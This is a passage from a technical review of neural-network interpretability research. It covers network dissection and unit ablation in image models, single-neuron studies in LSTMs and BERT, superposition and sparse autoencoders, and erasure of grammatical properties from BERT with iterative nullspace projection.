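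Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many categories matched concepts better than units important to one category or none. They examined the same units under an adversarial attack, which made tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, so that the network classified a ski resort as a bedroom. These changes lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activations changed most were those ranked in the ablations as important to the original category or the new one.

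### From a label to a role

Together, these results make it unlikely that the units merely correlate with what the network uses. The ablation shows that a unit matters for recognizing ski resorts, and a separate comparison with segmented photographs gives the unit its "snow" label, but neither experiment directly tests whether the unit matters *because* it responds to snow. A unit with an IoU of 10% is also active in many places without snow, and the ablation removes that activity too. A more direct test would edit the snow out of a photograph and check whether the change in the unit's activation accounts for the change in the network's answer.

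The choice of zero also affects the interpretation. A snow unit has low activations where there is no snow, so setting it to zero may signal to later layers that the picture contains no snow, rather than simply remove information about it. The network might then classify almost no photographs as ski resorts. If it rejected 93% of ski resorts and all other scenes, it would score exactly 53.5%. A two-way score near 50% therefore cannot show whether the information was missing or misleading.

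Activations are often replaced with their average instead of zero, but this is not necessarily less damaging. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two on a network for small images and found that averages did significantly more damage than zeros. The number of units that seem important can therefore depend on the replacement value.

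Even if the labels are right, the account does not explain how the 12 earlier layers turn pixels into a response to snow, or how the three later layers combine the responses to snow, mountains, houses and trees into a decision. Bau and colleagues interpret the units as splitting scene recognition into simpler sub-problems. The ablations fit that view, but they would also fit a network that added up evidence from each unit, or one in which snow counted only when mountains were present. Removing units in different combinations and comparing the joint effects with the separate ones would help distinguish these possibilities.

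### Removing trees and adding doors

A classifier's units respond to objects already in a picture, whereas a generator's units are computed before the picture is complete, so a researcher can intervene on them and check whether the objects in the picture change. Bau and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to turn random numbers into realistic images without human labels. They ran the segmentation model on the generated images and matched units to concepts as before. In a network that generates kitchens, the units that matched the most objects and parts were in the middle layers rather than the last ones.

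Unit 314 in the kitchen generator matched parts of windows. Its activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window. But the network often generated large windows when the unit was inactive, so the unit isn't necessary for them and other units must be able to produce them.

Bau and colleagues then intervened on groups of units in a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images. Buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. Some trees remained, so the network can also draw trees without these 20 units.

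Adding objects worked too, but only in some places. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units that best matched doors and raised their activations to the units' thresholds at a chosen position. This added a door of suitable size and style to a building, most easily where there was already a window, but almost never added one to a tree or the sky. The units can therefore cause a door to appear, but the rest of the network determines whether one does and what it looks like.

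Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, had introduced these interventions two years earlier, with a measure called the average causal effect:

average causal effect = (concept pixels with units switched on − concept pixels with units switched off) / concept pixels in unaltered images

If doors cover 3% of the image with the units switched on and 0.4% with them switched off, the effect is 2.6 percentage points. A unit that matches an object may not cause it, so the study searched for the group of units with the largest effect instead of relying on IoU alone.

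The effect depended on the kind of scene. In pictures of conference rooms, removing 20 units erased most people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. But windows were hard to remove from bedrooms. The suggested explanation is that the network has learned to treat some objects as optional and others as part of the scene, though the ablations do not test this against simpler explanations, such as redundancy among chair units.

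One of the 2018 ablations includes a control that most of the others lack. People picked out 20 units that were most active in images with visible flaws. Removing these units lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units instead left it at 43.17, so the improvement came from removing the units people had picked.

*GAN Dissection* also traced the effects of the door experiment through later layers. The same small change at layer 4 grew through the network and peaked around layer 12, and it affected the final layers more near buildings than near trees or sky. This shows where the effects diverge, but Bau and colleagues note that their method could not identify which computation suppresses a door in the sky.

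### Labels from a fixed list

Network dissection can only find concepts that are on its list. Most of the 1,452 "parts" on the 2020 list are the top, bottom, left or right half of an object. The segmentation model also makes mistakes. Its IoU averages 23.4% for objects, so a unit's low score may reflect those mistakes rather than a poor match with the concept.

The 2018 study compared automatic labels with human ones for the 512 units in one layer of a network that generates living rooms. For 201 units, at least half the people who described the unit's most active image regions used the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these units, and raters judged 149 of those labels accurate. One of the 47 units without a confident label consistently responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, a pattern that was not among the segmentation model's labels.

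People mistakenly called one unit a sofa unit because the highlighted regions in the 20 images that activated it most were mostly sofas. Across 1,000 images, it was active more often on ceilings than on sofas. A researcher who looks only at the strongest examples can therefore give a unit a convincing but misleading name.

Labels were also less reliable for early layers, so a texture label near the input deserves less trust than a label such as "snow" in a late layer. When Bau and colleagues asked people to rate the labels for AlexNet in 2017, the raters accepted 71% of those for its last convolutional layer but only 37% of those for its first. They accepted more of the human-written descriptions, 91% for the last layer and 82% for the first.

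### The dispute over selective units

Researchers already disagreed about whether units with a clear preference matter at all. Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's class selectivity as

class selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is its average activation for the category that activates it most and b is its average for the other categories. A unit with averages of 9 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.8. They then switched off single units and measured the damage to the whole task. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to damage, with a correlation of 0.095. In a network for small photographs the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so more selective units tended to matter *less*. They also found that networks that performed better on new images depended less on individual units. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods that focus on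 highly selective units may mislead researchers.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, including Bau, replied that overall accuracy hides damage to individual categories. Removing a single "bed" unit from an AlexNet trained on scenes lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. With 365 categories, a loss of 23 points in one lowers the average by just 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category.

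Among so many categories, one will often show a large drop by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random directions instead of units, and the largest drops were smaller. They also confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that removing more selective units hurt overall accuracy less. But removing these units did more damage to the category they affected most. Both groups' results can be right because they measured different things. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units matter to most categories, some to only a few and some to none.

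The same experiments show how far a label can predict a unit's role. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which category would be worst affected by removing a unit, using only how well the unit matched each visual concept. On new networks it was right for 38.7% of units, which is far better than guessing among 365 categories, but it was still wrong for most.

Class selectivity is also an imperfect substitute for the labels in network dissection. A unit labeled "snow" could be useful for many kinds of scene and so have low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features such as snow, so their result does not show whether units selective for such features matter.

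Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, later tested class selectivity without ablation by adding a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded it. In one network, a penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, selectivity fell by a factor of about 20, while accuracy fell by only 2 points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tested. Further checks indicated that the penalised networks had not just moved the selectivity to combinations of units.

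Networks can therefore learn to classify images with very little class selectivity in their units. This doesn't show that a network with selective units doesn't use them, because changing the training objective tests what a network has to learn, while ablation tests what a trained network depends on. Redundancy can also distort the results of ablating single units, as it does with attention heads. Bau and colleagues reduced this problem by removing up to 20 units together, but they ranked the units by removing them one at a time, so units with a backup elsewhere could still have ranked low.

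### From pictures to text

Researchers studied single units in image and text models in parallel. Bau and colleagues cite earlier studies that found units for tense, gender and sentiment in text models. Leavitt and Morcos describe a similar disagreement about text models, with one ablation study reporting that units selective for linguistic features were especially important and another finding unclear effects from removing a well-known sentiment neuron. *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* also lists a 2020 paper by Bau on rewriting the rules in a generative model, an idea that researchers later adapted to edit facts in language models.

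Network dissection needs few changes for text. An MLP neuron in a transformer has one activation per token, just as a convolutional unit has one per image position. A researcher can therefore replace the pixels with tokens and the segmentation model with labelled text, then calculate the overlap in the same way. The effects of an ablation are harder to interpret in a language model than in an image network. It is easy to see that a tree has disappeared from a picture while the church behind it is intact, but removing a neuron from a language model shifts the probabilities of thousands of next tokens, and the researcher has to decide in advance which shifts to measure.

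## Evidence from single neurons in language models

Researchers who study single neurons in language models usually choose properties with an obvious effect on the text, such as whether a review is favourable or a verb is singular. Most of the early studies used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks that update the same units at every step.

### The sentiment neuron

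Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training data had no sentiment labels. They fitted linear classifiers to the network's final state and found that one unit tracked sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

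*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* also showed that its sentiment unit influences what the network writes, by fixing the unit at 1 or −1 during generation. At 1 the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints, though some of these still contained positive sentences.

Radford and colleagues infer from the two accuracy scores that this unit holds almost all the network's sentiment information. But the scores would be the same if other units duplicated that information. Ruling this out would require training a classifier on the other 4,095 units. Duplication could also explain why removing a sentiment neuron had unclear effects in the study that Leavitt and Morcos cite.

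### Neurons that recur across translation models

Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for important neurons without choosing a property first. They reasoned that if separately trained models all develop a similar neuron, it probably matters. They trained 18 LSTM models, three for each of five target languages and three that only copied English. They scored each neuron by its best match in any other model:

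score(i) = max |ρ(i, j)| over all neurons j in the other models

Here ρ is the correlation between two neurons' activations on the same words. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the 50 highest-scoring of 500 neurons lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the 50 lowest-scoring neurons lowered BLEU by only 2 to 3 points.

Many of the top neurons tracked simple properties. A word's position in the sentence explained 92% of the variance in one neuron, and the word's identity explained 94% in another. A neuron in an English–Arabic model tracked tense. Its activation was positive on "recognizes" and negative on "published" and the irregular "held", but it was also weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments".

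To control the tense of a translation, Anthony Bau and colleagues set a neuron to a value calculated from its average activations for the two tenses. Changing one neuron turned past tense into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. In another 42% of the present-to-past cases, the translated word had no tense. Number and gender were harder to control, with success rates of at most 37% and 21%, respectively, using five neurons each. Bau and colleagues suggest that the model spreads these properties over more neurons. But they chose the neurons that best predicted each property, so they may also have missed neurons that the rest of the model relies on.

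### Ranking neurons with a probe

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked neurons with a linear probe. They trained it to predict a property such as part of speech and treated the neurons with the largest weights as the most important. To check the ranking, they gave the probe only the top or bottom 10% of neurons, first with its original weights and then after retraining. These are the results for English part-of-speech tagging in a translation model:

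| Neurons available | Original probe (%) | Retrained probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |

With the probe's original weights, the gap between the top and bottom neurons is 54 points, but after retraining it is less than 9. The large gap therefore mostly reflects which neurons the probe had learned to use, not where the information was. Giving each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6%, so even the full probe adds little beyond what the word itself predicts.

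Dalvi and colleagues also counted the neurons that made up the top quarter of the probe's weight for each label. They found only a couple for the names of months, but dozens for nouns and verbs. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports a similar contrast in transformers, with fewer neurons for interjections than for verbs. These counts depend partly on the probe's training penalty, which has one term that favours a few large weights and another that spreads weight over correlated neurons.

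Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that this method does not separate the quality of the probe from that of the ranking. They paired two probes with several rankings on multilingual BERT, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In some combinations, one probe did better with randomly chosen neurons, or even the lowest-ranked ones, than the other did with the top neurons from its own ranking. The more accurate probe was also less selective, which suggests that it memorised words.

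They also tested whether the model *uses* the highly ranked neurons. Zeroing revealed little, since about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 could usually be set to zero without changing the output. Instead, they shifted the chosen neurons from their average for one value of a property towards their average for the other:

new activation = old activation + α · (average for new value − average for old value)

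For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons changed a word's gender but not its dictionary form in 37% of cases, while zeroing the same neurons never did. In most cases, the best neurons to shift came from a ranking that compared each neuron's average activation for the two values of a grammatical attribute, without using a probe.

That comparison favours the simple ranking, because this intervention makes the largest changes to the neurons with the largest difference in averages. Antverg and Belinkov also left every word visible to the model, so their results concern how BERT reproduces a word it can see rather than how it predicts a missing one.

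### Naming a neuron after its top examples

Dalvi and colleagues named some neurons after the words that activated them most. For one "month" neuron, nine of the top ten words were months and the other was "presidential". In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), the apparent meaning of such neurons changed with the text used to test them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran BERT on sentences from four datasets and looked at which ones most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

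Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The researchers explain that similar sentences have similar hidden states, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of hidden-state space, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets.

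These "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's hidden state, not MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues' rotation argument gives no reason to expect such coordinates to be more meaningful than random directions, and in this study they were not. The results are therefore weaker evidence against labels for MLP neurons, but the warning about datasets applies to any label based on top examples. However, for 1.9% of neuron–word pairs, far more than chance would predict, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets.

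### Two units for grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, avoided the labelling problem by starting from behaviour. They switched off each of an LSTM's 1,300 units in turn and measured how often the model still preferred the correct verb form. Two units had notably large effects, unit 776 on sentences with plural subjects and unit 988 on sentences with singular ones.

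| Sentence type | Intact (%) | Unit 776 off (%) | Unit 988 off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | little change | little change |
| The boys greet | 100 | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |

An LSTM unit has a memory value that two gates update at every word:

new memory = f · old memory + i · candidate value

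Both gates take values between 0 and 1. A unit keeps its old value if the forget gate f is 1 and the input gate i is 0, and replaces it with the candidate if f is 0 and i is 1. In the two number units, the input gate opened at the subject and then closed, while the forget gate stayed near 1 until the verb. A noun between the subject and the verb, such as "cars", therefore had little effect on the stored number.

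Lakretz and colleagues then looked for units that could control these gates. They trained a probe to predict each word's depth in the syntax tree and examined the units with the largest weights. One of them, unit 1150, stayed active from the subject to the main verb, even when another verb came in between, and then its activity dropped abruptly. It had unusually strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative ones to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, these connections push the number units to keep their values.

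This evidence is unusually detailed because it combines ablation, activity over time and the weights between units, but it is still incomplete. Switching off all the syntax units together impaired agreement, but a more direct test would switch off unit 1150 alone and check whether the second noun then overwrites the stored number.

Neither number unit was needed for short sentences. A probe could read the subject's number from the rest of the network, but its predictions reversed when a noun with the opposite number appeared. Lakretz and colleagues found ten more units that tracked the number of the most recent noun. Ablating these ten together hurt performance on short sentences, although ablating any single unit had not. Ablating one unit at a time had therefore revealed how the network encodes number over long distances but not over short ones.

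### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a more ambitious claim about BERT, that a handful of MLP neurons express a particular fact. They used prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each neuron at the masked position by

attribution = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron is set to w, and P′ is the slope of that probability. The integral adds up the slope as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. Since nothing else is changed directly, the result is P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability falls when the neuron is set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 when the neuron is set to zero, the attribution is 0.15. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

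For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons whose attribution scores were at least a fifth of the highest score. To exclude neurons that respond to wording, it then kept only those shared by most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. The paper adjusted this sharing threshold until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five, so the resulting average of 4.13 doesn't show how many neurons BERT uses for a fact.

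Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, for example from 0.50 to about 0.35. Doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The same interventions on neurons chosen for high activation changed it by only −1.47% and −1.27%, respectively. The drop from zeroing partly follows from the method, which selects neurons whose removal lowers this probability. The increase from doubling is more informative because the selection did not test activations above normal.

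Dai and colleagues also collected new text from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on text that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on text that mentioned only the first part. For Dublin, the text that activated the neurons most stated that it was Ireland's capital, while the text that activated them least mentioned both places without saying so. These results could mean that the neurons represent the fact, or only that they respond to the word "capital" near "Ireland".

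Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They searched for neurons behind the choice between singular determiners ("this", "that") and plural ones ("these", "those"), and found one neuron for each. Grammar was as localised as facts by the method's own measures, and in the same upper layers.

Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words such as "these" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but usually appears with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons hold "token expression patterns", associations between words that often occur together, rather than knowledge. Across four sets of grammatical tests, suppression changed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices.

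The grammar results show that the method is not specific to facts. They do not prove that the neurons found for facts hold only word associations, because Niu and colleagues demonstrated the frequency effect on neurons for grammatical number. But anyone who calls these neurons "knowledge" still has to show that their effect persists when the same fact is worded very differently. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, a 2025 study of models that process images and text, measured both the damage to a target fact and the damage to other facts. One earlier method preserved other facts best, but its neurons had little effect on the target.

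### More features than neurons

Some neurons may respond to several unrelated things because the network has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that partly overlap. Elhage, Olah and colleagues demonstrated this in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Suppose a hidden state has only two units but has to represent three features. The network can assign them directions 120 degrees apart:

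A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The hidden state is the sum of the active features' directions. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the hidden state and that feature's direction.

| Active features | Hidden state | Scores for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
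| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, a later layer can recover it perfectly by setting negative scores to zero. When two are active, their scores are too low, and when all three are active, the scores cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studied a toy model that had to represent 1,000 features in far fewer dimensions. The more frequent features tended to be better represented.

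The first unit in this example responds to all three features. Setting it to zero erases A and lowers B's score from 1 to 0.75, so ablating it cannot isolate either feature. Rotating the two units does not help either, because two perpendicular directions cannot give each of three features its own direction.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a hidden state h into a much longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then reconstructs h as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each latent. In the standard version, training minimises

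‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ · Σ |zⱼ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most latents at zero. In the example above, an autoencoder with three latents could learn the directions A, B and C. In a real model nobody knows the true features, so accurate reconstruction does not show that the latents match them.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

If a sparse autoencoder's latents correspond to real concepts, a probe trained on them should need less data and be less easily misled than one trained directly on the model's hidden states. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by comparing the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, using hidden states from Google's Gemma-2-9B model.

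For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a linear probe on them. They also applied five ordinary methods, including a linear probe and an MLP, directly to the hidden state. They then tested whether choosing the best method on validation data gave better results on new examples when the latent-based probes were added to the other five methods.

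With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would pick a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. Latent-based probes did not meaningfully improve average performance when training data was scarce or one answer was rare. When some training labels were wrong, they were not meaningfully competitive with an ordinary linear probe. The ordinary linear probe also generally did better on eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

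One advantage of latents is that researchers can read descriptions of them. A probe for the phrase "living room" used a latent for mentions of living rooms, but also one for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the probe's performance on altered text. Latents also seemed useful for finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but Kantamneni and colleagues achieved similar results with simple methods without latents.

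These results are evidence against a practical benefit of the autoencoders tested, not against superposition. An autoencoder computes its latents from the hidden state, so it cannot add information, and a linear probe can already find a direction that combines many neurons. Comparing probes also does not show which features the model uses. Latents that are poor inputs for a classifier could still be useful for changing behaviour, and Kantamneni and colleagues cite earlier work in which latents helped remove bias from a classifier.

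### What neuron-level evidence misses

The best of these experiments show that changing one or a few neurons predictably changes a particular aspect of the output. Networks therefore do not always spread a property evenly over all their neurons. However, the changed neurons may encode only part of the property, and ablating a relevant neuron may have no effect because other neurons can compensate for its loss.

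Dai and colleagues examined neurons only at the masked position, where BERT predicts the answer, so their search would also miss any neurons that recognise "Ireland" at its own position and the attention heads that carry information from there. In a transformer, attention has to move information between words, so an MLP neuron cannot hold a value from one word to the next as an LSTM unit can. The LSTM's two number units are therefore not a model of how BERT or GPT-2 handles agreement.

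Even when one neuron has a clear effect, the model may encode the same property across many others. To test whether a model needs grammatical number at all, a researcher has to remove that information from the whole hidden state, along every direction that encodes it.

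## Evidence from erasing a property

Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties, such as part of speech, from BERT's hidden states to test whether the model got worse at predicting words. If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, removing it should cause errors. If the predictions barely change, part of speech probably contributed little to them, even if a probe can decode it accurately.

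They divided BERT-base into its 12 layers and the output matrix that turns the last hidden state into word scores. In the main experiments they altered the hidden states after the last layer and left the output matrix as it was. They removed six properties, one at a time:

- dependency labels (41 of them), which name a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as "subject"
- fine-grained part of speech (45 tags), which separates singular from plural nouns, for example
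- coarse part of speech (12 tags), such as "noun" or "verb"
- named-entity labels (19), such as "person" or "place"
- phrase start, which is whether a phrase begins at the word
- phrase end, which is whether a phrase ends there

One way to remove a property is to retrain the model until a second network can no longer detect it. In a 2021 talk, Elazar and colleagues objected that such training is slow and unstable, and that the result may no longer be the same model. They needed a method that changes the hidden states without changing the weights.

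### Projecting a property away

They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to remove information such as gender from word vectors. The method starts with an ordinary linear probe. For a property with two values, the probe computes the score w · h + b and checks whether it is positive. Only the part of the hidden state h that lies along the direction w affects this score. If w has length 1, that part is (w · h) w, and subtracting it gives

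h′ = h − (w · h) w = (I − w wᵀ) h

where I is the identity matrix. The probe is now useless, because

w · h′ = w · h − (w · h)(w · w) = 0

and every hidden state gets the same score, b. The vectors for which w · h = 0 form the nullspace of w, and the matrix P = I − w wᵀ moves each hidden state to the nearest point in it. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that this changes the distance between two hidden states by no more than the difference between their components along w. Two states with the same probe score therefore stay exactly as far apart as before.

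In the earlier two-unit example, the singular subjects had hidden states (3, −1) and (−1, 3), the plural ones had (1, −3) and (−3, 1), and the direction (1, 1) separated them. Scaled to length 1, this direction is w = (1, 1) / √2, and the projection becomes

P(x, y) = ((x − y) / 2, (y − x) / 2)

The erasure moves (3, −1) and (1, −3) to the same point, (2, −2), and the other two states to (−2, 2). Each point now represents one singular and one plural subject, so no probe can distinguish singular from plural. The other difference between the hidden states remains.

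The same projection can also destroy something the researcher wanted to keep. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and the second is 1 for words early in the sentence and −1 for late ones. If all the nouns in the training data come early and all the verbs come late, their hidden states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both coordinates predict part of speech equally well, so the probe again learns the direction (1, 1). The projection moves both kinds of word to (0, 0), which erases their position along with their part of speech. If the model's predictions then get worse, either loss could be responsible. The projection also fails to erase part of speech from a late noun, because it leaves the hidden state (1, −1) unchanged.

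In a hidden state with 768 dimensions, one projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property along another direction. INLP therefore trains a second probe on the projected states, removes its direction as well, and continues. Under standard training conditions each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so after k rounds

P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ − … − w_k w_kᵀ

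When a property has more than two values, the probe has one row of weights per label, and each round removes all the directions these rows span. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the latest probe scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.

Several rounds of erasure can remove much more than removing hand-picked directions does. For gender in word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten learned directions with ten they had defined from word pairs such as "he" and "she". A linear classifier could still sort words by gender with 80.7% accuracy after they removed the hand-picked directions, but with only 54.4% after they removed the learned ones.

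### Checking what the removal destroyed

Deleting parts of a hidden state can harm predictions whatever those parts encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated each experiment, removing as many random directions as INLP had removed. If random removal does as much damage as INLP, they conclude there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

Their other control addresses correlated features, such as word position in the example above. They attached 32 extra numbers to each altered hidden state to represent the word's true label, then retrained the output layer to use them. If accuracy returns to its original level, the label alone can make up for what INLP removed; otherwise, INLP also removed something else that the model needed.

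Good recovery is weaker evidence than poor recovery because, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, INLP may still have removed unrelated features for which the label happens to compensate. Adding the labels and retraining with intact hidden states also raised accuracy 3 to 4 points above the original model's, so full recovery should mean about 97% or 98% rather than 94%. It would also be useful to add the labels after removing random directions, to measure how much accuracy they can recover when the property was never the target.

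They decided against a control based on Hewitt and Liang's random word labels, because erasing the directions a probe learns from those labels would harm word prediction for reasons unrelated to grammar.

### Results when BERT can see the word

In the main experiment, the word that BERT had to predict was visible in the input, so the task was mostly to reproduce it. This is why the intact model is right 94% of the time. Most probing studies also use hidden states computed with the word visible. All figures except the number of directions are percentages, and the last four columns show how often BERT predicted the right word.

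| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Before removal | After removal | After random removal | Labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
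| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Coarse part of speech gives the most convincing positive result. Removing it lowered performance by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for removing random directions, and restoring the labels reversed the drop. Removing named-entity labels had a smaller but similarly clear effect.

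Phrase boundaries show the opposite pattern. A probe detected phrase starts with 85.12% accuracy, well above the 59.25% it would get by always giving the more common answer, yet their removal left BERT's accuracy slightly higher than before. An unchanged average could hide gains on some words and losses on others, but a second measure makes this unlikely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the model's probabilities before and after the removal, p and q, over the whole vocabulary:

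D = Σ p(word) · log(p(word) / q(word))

Removing either phrase property changed BERT's output probabilities by only 0.01, on a measure that is zero if no probability changes. Removing random directions gave the same value, while removing coarse part of speech gave 3.21. BERT's output matrix therefore made almost no use of the directions that INLP had removed for the phrase properties.

Elazar and colleagues infer that phrase boundaries slightly harm word prediction at this point in the model, but gains of 0.21 and 0.32 points are weak evidence for that. They also suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them after the last layer, which their later experiments partly support.

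### Does probe accuracy predict importance?

Named entities had the highest probe accuracy but only the fourth-largest loss, and dependency labels had the lowest probe accuracy but the largest loss. Elazar and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.085 on a scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.871) between probe accuracy and importance across the six properties. They conclude that a high probe score does not imply that later parts of the network use the information.

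Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated. With six data points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study would have missed even a fairly strong relationship.

The result also depends on how one measures probe performance and importance. The named-entity probe scored 93.53%, but 86.09% of words have the same label, so the probe gained only 7 points over always guessing that label. The probe for fine-grained part of speech gained 76 points. Ranking the properties by this gain instead of by raw accuracy raises the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy to 0.77. Keeping the raw probe scores but measuring importance as the extra damage compared with random removal gives a correlation of 0.58. Neither correlation is significant, but neither is evidence that probe scores are uninformative about importance.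 Phrase start is better evidence for the general conclusion than the correlation, because a single counterexample is enough to establish it.

### Results when the word is masked

Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word masked, as in BERT's training. The intact model's accuracy fell to about 57%, because it had to predict the word from its context.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Before removal | After removal | After random removal | Labels restored |
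|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 820 | 71.19 | 56.98 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 20.46 |
| Fine part of speech | 675 | 78.32 | 56.98 | 6.01 | 24.69 | 59.51 |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 84.40 | 56.98 | 33.28 | 54.55 | 66.49 |
| Named entity | 95 | 90.68 | 57.71 | 48.39 | 56.88 | 60.35 |
| Phrase start | 35 | 85.53 | 57.71 | 56.89 | 57.46 | 60.97 |
| Phrase end | 52 | 83.21 | 57.71 | 56.19 | 57.27 | 60.80 |

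Removing coarse part of speech or named entities again lowers accuracy much more than removing the same number of random directions. Removing phrase boundaries now lowers accuracy slightly more than random removal does, by 0.6 points for phrase start and 1.1 points for phrase end.

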